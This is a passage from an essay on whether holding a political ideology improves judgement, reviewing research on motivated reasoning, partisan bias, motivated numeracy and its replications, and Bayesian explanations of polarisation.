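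Oakeshott included Hayek in this criticism. He wrote of Hayek's earlier book *The Road to Serfdom* that "a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite", but that it belonged to the same style of politics (quoted by the libertarian foundation FEE). Hayek's view was closer to Oakeshott's than this criticism suggests. He thought principles often worked best as an unspoken feeling that certain things "are not done", and that eighteenth-century England had followed its principles more faithfully than France because the English talked about them less.

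Oakeshott's objection weakens the statistical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* points out that even a rule as simple as "no vehicles in the park" takes some judgement to apply. Political principles take much more. Hayek himself complained that "laissez-faire" had never specified the proper functions of government. If two sincere believers in the same principle reach opposite conclusions about a rent cap, the variance in their decisions remains, but it now comes from disagreement about what the principle forbids instead of whether the cap would work.

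But a tradition can be wrong too, and the people most skilled in it may be the last to notice. Oakeshott lists votes for women among the projects that came from the rationalist style of politics. Experienced politicians had run Britain for centuries without letting women vote, and their practical knowledge gave them little reason to change. Reformers who thought that everyone subject to the law should have a say in making it could see the error much sooner.

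### Which principle?

None of these arguments shows which principle to adopt. Suppose the second adviser's theory had said that the tax would raise rents by 8 percent. Her estimates would vary just as little, but her bias would be 4 and her error 17, almost twice that of the adviser who believed the latest study. With only one study available, her theory helps as long as it is within about 4.2 points of the truth. A socialist and a libertarian who are equally firm get the same reduction in variance, but at most one of them may be close enough to the truth to benefit from it. Hayek accepted that nobody can prove an ideology but thought people might need one anyway, and people who hold the opposite ideology can make the same argument.

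A person is entitled to rely on a principle only if she knows something about her own errors and the principle's. Suppose Nora is considering the principle that governments should never cap prices. She could check how often her expectations of past housing measures were wrong, and whether they were usually too hopeful. She would also need the principle's record in cases that played no part in persuading her of it, just as researchers test a statistical method on data that weren't used to develop it. If she believes in the principle because rent caps failed in three cities, she has to check it against other cities.

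She would also have to know where the principle stops working. A price cap usually leads competing firms to supply less. But a monopoly can raise its price by holding back supply, so a well-chosen cap can lead it to supply more. Nora therefore could not rely on the principle's good record on rents to oppose a cap on what her town's only water company charges. An ideology typically covers taxes, schools, policing and war as well as prices, and few people have checked its record on more than one or two of these.

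If the principle passes these tests, Nora can reasonably refuse to make exceptions without being dogmatic in the ordinary sense. She might vote against every rent cap for five years, however appealing the proposal, and then look at what happened in the cities that adopted one. Like the senator, she would be protected from momentary pressure, but she could still find out that her principle was wrong.

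## Motivated reasoning: the evidence that ideology distorts judgement

Nora's plan to hold her principle for five years and then look at the results works only if she reads the results fairly. Suppose she has opposed rent caps and then finds a study of a city where rents fell after the council capped them. She may spend an hour looking for flaws in it, although she accepted a study with the opposite result after reading only the summary. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, because her wish to reach a particular conclusion shapes how she reasons.

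People readily see bias in their political opponents. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 951 visitors to a research website how well "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Each party's supporters thought the other side was much more biased than their own.

### Kunda's account

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people can't believe whatever they like. Someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion looks for reasons that would persuade an impartial observer, and she accepts the conclusion only if she finds enough of them. But her wish affects which facts, memories and rules of inference come to mind, so she might have found reasons for the opposite conclusion if she had wanted that instead. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows.

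Much of Kunda's evidence concerns people's opinions of themselves. In one set of experiments, researchers led some participants to think that being extraverted was an advantage and others to think that being introverted was. The second group recalled more occasions when they had acted like introverts, and recalled them faster. But there was a limit to how far participants' opinions moved. Extraverts in both groups still rated themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did. Similarly, people who had agreed to endorse a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it afterwards, but they still opposed it.

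If Kunda is right, ideology will distort judgements much more when the question needs more interpretation. Nora can't easily deny that rents fell if the city publishes the figures, but she has much more freedom in deciding why they fell. She can credit a recession or a new housing estate, and either may be the real cause.

### Search, scrutiny, standards and memory

Bias can start with what people choose to read. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge let students choose which arguments about gun control or affirmative action to read. The students saw only each argument's source before opening it, such as the National Rifle Association or a group opposed to handguns. Taber and Lodge asked them to be even-handed, but the students opened more arguments from the side they already agreed with.

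Taber and Lodge also had students read and rate a fixed set of arguments for and against each policy. The students rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They spent longer on the opposing arguments and used much of that time to think of objections. Many finished with more extreme views than they started with. These effects were strongest among students who had strong opinions or knew a lot about politics.

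The arguments for and against weren't the same, so some may really have been better than others. That can't explain why supporters and opponents each preferred their own side's arguments, but it makes the size of the bias hard to measure. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had avoided this problem in 1979 by holding the quality of the evidence constant. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and gave each student two invented studies. In one, the death penalty deterred murder, and in the other it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method showed deterrence, so that each method supported the death penalty for some students and counted against it for others.

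Students tended to rate a study as better research when its result agreed with their own view of the death penalty. A student might reasonably think that comparing neighbouring states is a poor method, but her opinion of the method shouldn't depend on the result. After reading both studies, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents said they were more against it. The ratings are stronger evidence than these reported changes in opinion, because the students were only estimating how far their own opinions had moved.

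People also demand more evidence before accepting bad news than good news. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result, and retested themselves more often, than students who believed it meant they were healthy. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich has said that we ask whether we can believe a welcome conclusion, but whether we must believe an unwelcome one.

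Voters may similarly judge a policy less critically when their own party supports it. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen described a welfare policy to students and told them that either most Democrats or most Republicans in Congress supported it. Students from both parties liked the same policy better when their own party backed it. This is good evidence of partisan bias but not against ideology, because liberal students would even support a harsh welfare policy if they thought Democrats favoured it, and a firmer attachment to liberal ideas might have stopped them.

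Finally, people's political views affect what they remember. Steven Frenda and colleagues (2013) showed more than 5,000 readers of the magazine *Slate* a mixture of real political events and invented ones. Among the invented events, conservatives were more likely than liberals to "remember" Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran, while liberals were more likely to "remember" George W. Bush spending Hurricane Katrina on holiday with a baseball star.

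### How large the bias is

Ditto and colleagues combined the results of 51 American experiments, with 18,815 participants in total, to estimate how large partisan bias usually is. They included an experiment only if people on both sides judged information that was virtually identical except for its political implications. Participants also had to judge the information itself, for example by rating a study's methods or a politician's conduct. It wasn't enough to ask for their view of the death penalty afterwards, since someone who began in favour can reasonably stay in favour after reading one study. (Some critics think that differing prior beliefs could explain even the ratings of the studies.)

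The average bias was a correlation of r = .245, where 0 would mean that people rated friendly and unfriendly information equally and 1 would mean that the political slant fully determined their ratings. If half the participants see each version, this means that ratings of the friendly version are on average about half a standard deviation higher. On a quality scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same study would score about one point higher among people who liked its result. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the friendly version would give the higher rating about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias.

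So the bias is real but modest, and most of the variation in people's ratings comes from other factors. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a given experiment could be anywhere from almost nothing to about .49, which would raise the 64 percent to 78. They couldn't explain why experiments differed so much, because the size of the bias did not vary reliably by topic, type of participant or whether the information was scientific.

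The average may be somewhat too high, because the 42 published experiments had an average bias of .266 and the nine unpublished ones only .139. Other checks found no sign that researchers had withheld weak results, but the nine may be only a small share of the unpublished experiments that exist.

It is also unclear how much of this bias comes from ideology. In 27 of the experiments, researchers varied who had proposed or done something, as Cohen did, so loyalty to a party or group could produce the whole effect. In the other 24 they varied the content, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did, and the average bias was .236, so people do not need a party label to be biased. But many people know their party's position on gun control or abortion, and few of these experiments could separate the wish to defend a view of society from the wish to agree with one's friends. Kalmoe warned that for many Americans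 a left-right label is little more than another name for their party.

### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

Ditto and colleagues found almost no difference in bias between liberals and conservatives, with averages of .235 and .255 respectively. When they compared the two groups within each experiment, the average gap was .009, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Psychologists have long suspected instead that conservatives are more biased, partly because they score higher on average on measures such as the need for order and certainty.

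But the gap was often large in individual experiments. In John Bullock's experiment on health care (2011), the bias was .449 among conservatives and .106 among liberals. In an experiment by Jarret Crawford and colleagues (2013) on several social policies, liberals had a bias of .536, while conservatives leaned slightly towards the liberal material.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost criticised the claim that liberals and conservatives are equally biased in 2019. They argued that the experiments covered a small, unrepresentative set of issues, which researchers had chosen partly because both sides would be biased about them. They wanted a sample large enough to represent all the political disagreements between the two sides. They also thought social psychologists were too eager to treat the sides as equivalent.

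Ditto (2019) replies in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that most of the experimenters weren't trying to compare liberals with conservatives. Only 11 of the 48 suitable articles contained enough information to calculate a separate figure for each side, so he and his colleagues had to ask the other researchers for their data. The experiments also covered many of the most disputed issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control, immigration, health care and global warming. He suggests that if mostly liberal researchers did choose topics selectively, they might just as easily have chosen ones that hid liberal bias. He doubts that anyone could list all political opinions and draw a fair sample from them.

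Ditto also defends using topics on which both sides have something at stake, because an issue that only conservatives care about would make liberals look fair-minded whether or not they were. This seems right, but the resulting average measures how biased each side is when both are under similar pressure, not how often each side is under pressure in real politics. Conservatives or liberals who hold more cherished beliefs that conflict with the evidence will have more occasions to be biased.

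Two equally biased groups can also differ in how wrong they are. Suppose both discount unwelcome studies by a third. If the evidence on a question is evenly divided, they will end up about equally far from the truth. If nine studies in ten support one group, its bias will do it little harm on that question, while the other group will discount most of the evidence. The experiments were not meant to find out which group the real evidence supports, since the researchers invented and balanced the evidence they used.

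### Logic with an unwelcome conclusion

A reader who distrusts a study can defend her distrust by citing other evidence on the subject, but she can't do this with a syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. Whether it does follow depends only on the argument's form, so knowledge of politics is neither needed nor relevant when checking it.

Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, asked Americans to judge syllogisms that included made-up words. One had the premises that all expansions of health care are "wuns" and that all wuns are bankrupting the country, and it concluded that all expansions of health care are bankrupting the country. Most liberals would dislike this conclusion, but it follows from the premises. A liberal can accept that the argument is valid and still reject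 its conclusion by denying that all wuns are bankrupting the country.

Another syllogism had the premises that all dangers to our traditions are "pavs" and that all pavs are same-sex marriages. It concluded that all same-sex marriages are dangers to our traditions. This is invalid because the premises imply only the reverse, that all dangers to our traditions are same-sex marriages. In the same way, all dogs are mammals and all mammals are animals, but it doesn't follow that all animals are dogs.

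In the largest of their four studies, 439 people each judged 12 political syllogisms and 12 neutral ones. The table shows the share of political syllogisms that people at each end of the scale judged correctly. There were only about 40 people at each end.

| Type of syllogism | Very liberal participants | Very conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, liberal conclusion | 87% | 74% |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | 74% | 91% |
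| Invalid, liberal conclusion | 40% | 59% |
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | 52% | 40% |

People on both sides were better at recognising a valid argument when they liked its conclusion and better at spotting a flaw when they didn't. They also generally tended to call arguments valid, which is why the scores in the bottom two rows are so low. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on neutral syllogisms. Offering ten cents for each correct answer, which could almost double a participant's pay, did not remove the effect. Keller and colleagues found a similar effect of environmentalism among German participants. They report that Aspernäs and colleagues (2023) found one in a representative sample of Swedes, on topics such as climate change and gender-neutral education.

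The scores suggest a slightly different conclusion from the claim in the paper's title that ideology impairs logical reasoning. Across all participants in the largest study, accuracy was 66 percent on political syllogisms and 68 percent on neutral ones. At the two ends of the ideological scale, the loss was about six points. Ideology made people miss flaws in arguments they liked but helped them find flaws in arguments they disliked, and the two effects partly offset each other. A strong liberal or conservative who reads a balanced mix of arguments would therefore lose only a little accuracy overall, although about 60 percent of her errors would favour her own side. If she read only her own side's arguments, as Taber and Lodge's students preferred to, she would miss more of their flaws without the offsetting gain from judging opposing arguments.

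### Does skill at reasoning protect people?

One might hope that people who reason well would be less biased. In the best-known experiment on this, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, found that they were more biased. The researchers measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and willingness to reason with numbers, and gave each of them a table of results to interpret. Some people saw the results of a trial of a skin cream:

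| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. More patients used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between proportions. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 25 percent got worse, compared with 16 percent of the 128 who didn't, so patients who used the cream did worse. The 223 users who got better outnumber both the 75 users who got worse and the 107 non-users who got better, and the researchers had chosen the numbers so that either of these quick comparisons would give the wrong answer. Of all participants, 59 percent got their problem wrong.

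Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed the number of cities where crime rose and the number where it fell. For each topic, the researchers switched the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime.

On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. On the gun ban problem, people were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. That advantage was 25 percentage points among people of low numeracy and 45 among people of high numeracy.

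Kahan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people use their numerical skill selectively, when the obvious answer is unwelcome. Suppose a numerate liberal sees a table that, read quickly, seems to show that the gun ban increased crime. She doesn't like that answer, so she looks again, works out the proportions and finds that the ban reduced it. If the headings are swapped, the table seems at first to show that the ban reduced crime. She likes that answer, so she stops there and gets it wrong. A less numerate liberal wants the welcome answer just as much, but often can't find it when it takes arithmetic.

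The estimates fit this account. High numeracy raised liberals' chance of a correct answer by 32 percentage points when the answer was welcome and by 11 when it wasn't. For conservatives, the figures were 21 and 3. The researchers add that reasoning this way can make sense for the individual. One citizen's mistake about gun control doesn't change the law, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them about it. Her reasoning would then be instrumentally rational, even though it is a poor way to learn the truth.

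The estimate of the extra bias among numerate people was not very precise. It was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, with mixed results.

Bradley Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in 2017 that they failed to find the effect. But their study had only 55 participants, and a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's own research group, questioned whether it was a convincing replication. In the same year, Kahan and Ellen Peters successfully repeated the experiment with 1,596 people. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, count three more successful replications by other researchers, including one in Australia on climate change.

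But Connor and colleagues did not find the effect themselves. They gave 746 people, most of them British, a table on whether stricter border rules reduced radicalisation among immigrants. Participants were again more accurate when the answer suited their outlook, but this bias was no larger among the more numerate. The study may have missed a moderate difference, because the researchers could afford fewer than half of the 1,600 participants they had planned. They had also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic online first, which might have changed how numerate people approached the problem.

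Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 Americans six problems each, on topics including gun control, welfare and climate change. People did better when the correct answer favoured their side, and the advantage was about the same at every level of numeracy. Numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. This study is a weaker test of Kahan's explanation than it looks, because the researchers inadvertently used numbers for which one of the quick comparisons gave the correct answer. A numerate person who disliked that answer and checked it would only have confirmed it.

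The most serious challenge is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues. They fixed their design and analysis before collecting data, which prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that works. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), by Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, reports that the study was large enough to detect the effect but did not find it. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other failures to replicate the effect, including a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues that tried to address criticisms of the earlier replications.

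Strömbäck and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with about 1,200 Swedes. People who thought of themselves as Swedes more than as citizens of the world were 14 points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees. People who valued equality over free choice in hiring were 13 points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that companies with gender quotas had performed worse. Numeracy reduced the bias about refugees but increased the bias about quotas. If numeracy can do either, we can't infer its general effect from an experiment on a single topic such as gun control.

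The researchers also gave half the participants only 45 seconds for each table, which neither increased nor reduced bias. Time pressure should have increased bias if it came from hasty, emotional reactions, and reduced it if it came from clever rationalising. Keller and colleagues describe a similar result from an American study of syllogisms by Calvillo and colleagues (2020). People who tended to question their first reaction judged more syllogisms correctly, but politics swayed them about as much as it swayed everyone else.

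All three of these later experiments, which covered several topics and more than one country, found that people read data better when they like the answer. The claim that the most numerate people are the most biased has held up much less well and shouldn't be treated as a general law. Still, numeracy hasn't reliably removed the bias. If Nora is good with numbers, she can expect to make fewer mistakes, but she can't assume that the remaining ones will be spread evenly between the two sides.

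It may help more to make the evidence harder to misread. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023), a small conference report, found that people's first conclusions from numerical information favoured their ideology, but the bias fell significantly when the researchers simplified the problem. Kunda's account would predict this, since a clearer table leaves less room to justify the wrong answer. Baker and colleagues found no such benefit from easier problems, although their hard problems were easier than they had intended. Still, a council that wants its rent figures to persuade people on both sides would do no harm by printing the percentages next to the raw numbers.

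## Bias, or reasonable use of different starting beliefs?

People rate a study as better research when they like its result, and many psychologists take this as a sign of bias. But suppose Nora has read a dozen careful studies in which rent caps reduced building, and a thirteenth finds that a cap increased it. She has good reason to suspect a mistake in the thirteenth, even if she had been hoping that caps would work. Critics of the research on motivated reasoning think many of its participants may have had similar reasons to doubt the studies whose results they disliked.

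### How an unbiased reader can distrust unwelcome evidence

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) describes a hypothetical climate sceptic who reads a scientific report on global warming and a news article about the "great climate hoax". She dismisses the report and believes the article. She may be protecting her opinion, or she may want the truth but distrust scientists and trust the newspaper. Her behaviour is the same either way, which Druckman and McGrath call observational equivalence. The explanation matters for persuading her. If she only distrusts scientists, the same facts from a source she trusts might change her mind, but if she is protecting her opinion, they probably won't.

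A simple calculation shows how much two people can disagree about a study even when neither has a motive to favor one conclusion. Suppose reliable studies reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and the rest do so 50 percent of the time. Readers can't tell which kind a new study is, so they give it a 50 percent chance of being reliable. The study then reports that a certain claim is false.

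Consider a reader who gave the claim an 80 percent chance of being true. A reliable study would report "false" if the claim were true and the study made a mistake (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or if the claim were false and the study got it right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). Together these have a probability of 0.26. A coin-flip study would report "false" with a probability of 0.5. So, for her:

chance that the study is reliable = 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) = 34 percent

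The same calculation for readers with other starting beliefs gives these results:

| Belief in the claim beforehand | Chance that the study is reliable, after it reports "false" | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |

The first and last readers now disagree about the quality of the research, much as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did in the 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. But all three readers have moved towards "false", including the one who thinks the study was probably a coin flip. If she then read a second study with the opposite result, the two would cancel out and she would return to 80 percent, though she would think the study she agreed with was about twice as likely to be reliable as the other. So the calculation can explain why the students rated the two studies differently, but not why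 they said reading both had strengthened their views.

It also shows how someone can misuse a reasonable prior. After the first reader marks the study down to 34 percent, she may use that lower figure to decide how far to change her mind. She would then end up at 70 percent instead of 63, because she would have counted her prior twice.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects both standard experimental designs. Changing a study's result, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did, changes both whether participants like it and whether it fits what they already believed. Changing which party supports a policy, as Cohen did, can give participants information as well as a motive. A Democrat who learns that Democrats support a welfare plan may want to like it, but she has also learned that people who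 share her values have looked at it and approved.

Someone who distrusts an unwelcome study may not be biased, if good evidence supports her starting belief and she gives it the right weight. She may also read the study fairly in light of her starting belief but inherit a bias from it, because she held it more strongly than her earlier evidence justified. Or she may be biased by a motive, so that she would have judged the same study differently if she had wanted the other answer.

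### Separating motives from priors

To detect a motive, researchers have to vary what people want to be true separately from what they have reason to believe. One way is to pay for correct answers, which changes people's motives without changing their priors. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes another, by the economist Michael Thaler. He first asked each participant for the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. He then gave them a message, which might or might not be true, saying that the answer was above or below that number. Like the reader in the middle row of the table, participants had no reason to trust one message more than the other. They still tended to trust the message that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

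Thaler's result is hard to explain without a motive, but people rarely get political information in that form. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, used descriptions of scientific studies instead. In four experiments with 4,010 participants in total, some people rated a study's methods before learning its result and others rated them afterwards. The first group's ratings serve as an impartial benchmark because the result couldn't influence them.

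In the first experiment in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), participants read about a comparison of murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, one with the death penalty and one without. They rated its methods, judging, for example, whether ten pairs was an appropriate sample and how well the murder rate measured violent crime. The comparison found a lower murder rate in the death penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. Among participants who didn't know this result, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods about equally. Strong opponents who knew the result rated the methods nearly a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than equally strong opponents who didn't. Supporters' ratings hardly differed between the two groups.

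The second experiment used a real finding that trigger warnings do not reduce anxiety, and the bias was about half as strong. In the last experiment, participants read that either liberals or conservatives were more biased. Both groups judged the study more harshly when it criticised their own side, to about the same degree.

Celniker argues that someone who only wanted the truth would not let a study's result affect her view of its methods. But the readers in the worked example all gave the study a 50 percent chance of being reliable before they knew its result, and they disagreed about its reliability afterwards even though none of them had a motive to favor either result. The example also fits Celniker's finding that people marked down unwelcome studies more than they marked up welcome ones. For the reader who starts out 80 percent sure of her view, an unwelcome result lowers the study's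 chance of being reliable by 16 percentage points, while a welcome result raises it by only 10.

The specific questions that participants answered make this explanation less convincing. A surprising result is a reason to suspect a hidden mistake, but it shouldn't affect whether comparing ten pairs of states is enough, because the researchers compared ten pairs whatever they found. However, participants' answers to the different questions were closely related, so some people may have answered every question with their overall impression of the study.

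Celniker also asked people separately whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it worked. When he took both answers into account, in the first experiment only the belief that the death penalty worked was related to bias, while in the second only support for trigger warnings was related to it. In the two larger experiments, preferences and expectations each had some separate effect, but most of their influence overlapped. An effect of preferences suggests that the bias is partly motivated, because wanting the death penalty is no evidence that it deters murder. But he measured each attitude with a single question, so stated support may partly reflect expectations that the other question missed. His experiments show that knowing a result changes how people judge the methods behind it, but they provide weaker evidence about why.

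Some behaviour is harder to explain by priors. *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026) reports that people who found a result offensive agreed with contradictory complaints. They thought the researchers were both unintelligent and crafty manipulators, and that the finding was both preposterous and old news. A strong prior might justify calling a finding preposterous, but not also calling it old news.

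People can also accept weak evidence too readily. In four studies, *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) found that people were more willing to count an anecdote or a single non-expert's opinion as evidence when it supported what they wanted to believe. Someone with a strong prior may reasonably think that an agreeable anecdote is more likely to be true, but her prior doesn't make an anecdote a better kind of evidence.

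### Partisans do move towards the facts

If motives largely controlled what partisans believe, unwelcome facts should rarely persuade them and might even strengthen the beliefs they contradict. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to find such a "backfire effect" in 2010. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did.

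The backfire effect has rarely appeared since. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no reliable backfire. Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that backfire doesn't explain why political misperceptions last. People usually become somewhat more accurate after a correction, but the improvement fades, and politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim.

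In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), the political scientist Alexander Coppock brought together many experiments in which some participants, chosen at random, read arguments or facts about a policy. People who had started on opposite sides moved in the direction of the information by small and roughly equal amounts. The similar size of the shifts is stronger evidence against motivated reasoning than the shifts alone, because a biased reader who discounts unwelcome evidence by a third will still move towards it, but less far than someone who welcomes it. Coppock found little sign of such a gap. His results also explain how people can learn from the same facts and still disagree, since two sides that both move five points to the left stay as far apart as before.

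Most people in such experiments read calmly and alone. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports that evidence persuaded partisans whether or not it suited their side, but persuaded them less in hostile settings.

Outside experiments, very clear evidence can also lower people's opinion of their own party. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied Partygate, the British scandal over parties at government offices during Covid lockdowns. A video about it came out unexpectedly while a nationally representative survey was under way. Onishi found that the video made even the governing party's supporters think less of its handling of the pandemic, feel less warmly towards it and become less likely to say they would vote for it. Opposition supporters' views hardly changed, probably because their opinion of the government was already so low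 that it had little room to fall.

Onishi expects this response when the misconduct is severe, the evidence is clear, and voters can see which party is responsible. A criminal conviction also seems to be clear evidence, but Dolan (2026), in *Donald Trump and Hunter Biden convictions shed light on the mental gymnastics*, reports on research in which voters put more effort into defending convicted politicians from their own party. One difference may be that voters can accept that a jury convicted someone and still call the trial political, whereas they have less freedom to reinterpret what they have watched on video.

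### Advocates or truth-seekers?

In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Williams (2023) accepts that much of the older evidence for partisan bias can be explained without it. Supporters of different parties read different news, know different people and trust different experts, so they could reach different conclusions even if they cared only about the truth. Williams thinks the debate has stalled partly because nobody has properly explained why party loyalty would motivate people to believe things that aren't true.

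Williams argues that loyalty turns people into advocates. Partisans want their party to succeed, so they look for ways to defend it and attack its opponents, much as a press secretary does for a politician. A press secretary usually knows she is doing this, but according to Williams, ordinary partisans do it automatically and don't notice that it affects what they believe. A good press secretary will find a favourable reading of almost anything, but she doesn't deny what everyone has seen. If partisans behave the same way, this could explain why they turn against a government over a video but not over ambiguous economic figures.

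*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) explains the same loyalty as an attempt to be accurate. It argues that people who rely on someone else's word should ask whether that person is likely to know the answer and to be honest with them. Fellow partisans often meet both conditions. Someone who wants the government to make medicine affordable for everyone has reason to prefer advice on drug pricing from an expert who shares that aim, since an expert with other aims may recommend a plan that achieves something else. On bitterly disputed topics, people on the other side also have more to gain by misleading them.

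Such trust sometimes extends to subjects where politics should be irrelevant. In a 2019 experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues, people classifying unfamiliar shapes preferred advice from those who shared their politics. Marks and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected these advisers to be more honest, though not more skilled. This explanation seems strained, since nobody has an obvious reason to lie about shapes.

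A more serious objection is that people often get their values from their party. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky found that when people's opinions on an issue no longer matched their party's, 53 percent of those who resolved the conflict changed their opinion and 28 percent changed their party. If a voter favours public health care because her party does, her agreement with the party's experts is not independent evidence that they are right.

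The accuracy account predicts that people will rely less on their party when they have other information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) tested this in two large experiments. Learning about a policy made people less influenced by which party supported it, but thinking harder about it did not. So people seem to use the party's position partly as a substitute for facts they don't have.

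Little and Nunnari's own experiments test Williams's theory more directly. They rely on the principle that someone who receives all the evidence and follows Bayes' rule should reach the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in. If a motive affects how she reads evidence, the order will matter, because the motive can only affect how she reads the evidence she receives after acquiring it.

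In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans judged six real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants read one argument for or against each proposal, and learned either that their own party's politicians supported it and the other party's opposed it, or the reverse. Their own party's support raised their stated chance of voting for a proposal by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading an argument for it rather than against it. But the effect was no larger when they learned the parties' positions before reading the argument than when they learned them afterwards. So participants gave their party's opinion a lot of weight, but there was no sign that it changed how they read the argument.

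In the second experiment, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each of three proposals, with the side chosen at random. When they learned their side after reading four pieces of information, those arguing in favour ended up about 7 points more likely to support the proposal than those arguing against it. The gap was about 12 points when they learned their side before reading. The information was the same, so knowing which side they had to defend seems to have changed how they read it.

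These results support the part of Williams's theory that says advocacy biases people, but not the part that says party loyalty automatically makes them advocates. However, the researchers needed proposals that people didn't already associate with a party, and partisans may become advocates more readily on abortion or immigration. If the finding does extend to those issues, activists, politicians and people who argue about politics every day are at greater risk of bias than the average voter, and they are also the people most likely to have an ideology.

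### How rational people can move further apart

In the worked example, evidence moved everyone in the same direction. Economists have proved that shared evidence on a single question cannot push two people who follow Bayes' rule towards opposite ends if they agree about what the evidence means. Real partisans often move apart after the same events, but this is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems, because they usually have beliefs about several questions at once and the proof covers only one.

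Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, gives an example with two questions, whether a liberal or a conservative policy is better on the economy, and the same for immigration. A liberal and a conservative both start out fairly unsure. They then learn that the two questions have the same answer, so that either the liberal policy is better on both or the conservative one is. They don't learn which. Each of them rules out the mixed possibilities and scales up the other two:

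| Which policies are better | Liberal, before | Liberal, after | Conservative, before | Conservative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both issues | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Liberal on the economy only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Liberal on immigration only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Conservative on both issues | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

Before the news, the liberal gave the liberal economic policy a 62.5 percent chance (37.5 + 25) of being the better one, and the conservative gave it 37.5 percent. Afterwards, the liberal gave it 75 percent and the conservative gave it 25 percent. The same happened on immigration. They moved apart on both issues, although they saw the same evidence and made no mistakes.

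Danenberg also proves that this can happen only in special circumstances. With two issues and two possible answers to each, essentially the only shared evidence that can permanently push people apart on both is evidence that the answers go together. People might think they have such evidence if they learn that liberals and conservatives regard mixed positions as inconsistent. But Williams points out that parties mostly bundle their positions for practical reasons, such as building a coalition, and that views on abortion and the minimum wage have no obvious logical connection. Someone who infers from the parties' bundles that the right answers go together has misunderstood her evidence, even if she calculates correctly from it.

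Distrust of the speaker can also push people's opinions further apart. Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages from former congressmen calling for action on climate change. None of the messages increased their support, and three reduced it. A Republican might reasonably become less supportive if she thinks the speaker is well informed but wants the opposite of what she wants, since his recommendation is then a reason to oppose the policy. That explanation works better for messages from Democrats, but some came from a Republican.

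Models like these show that polarisation alone doesn't prove that anyone is biased. They don't show that actual voters polarised by these routes.

### Is a prior that comes from an ideology justified?

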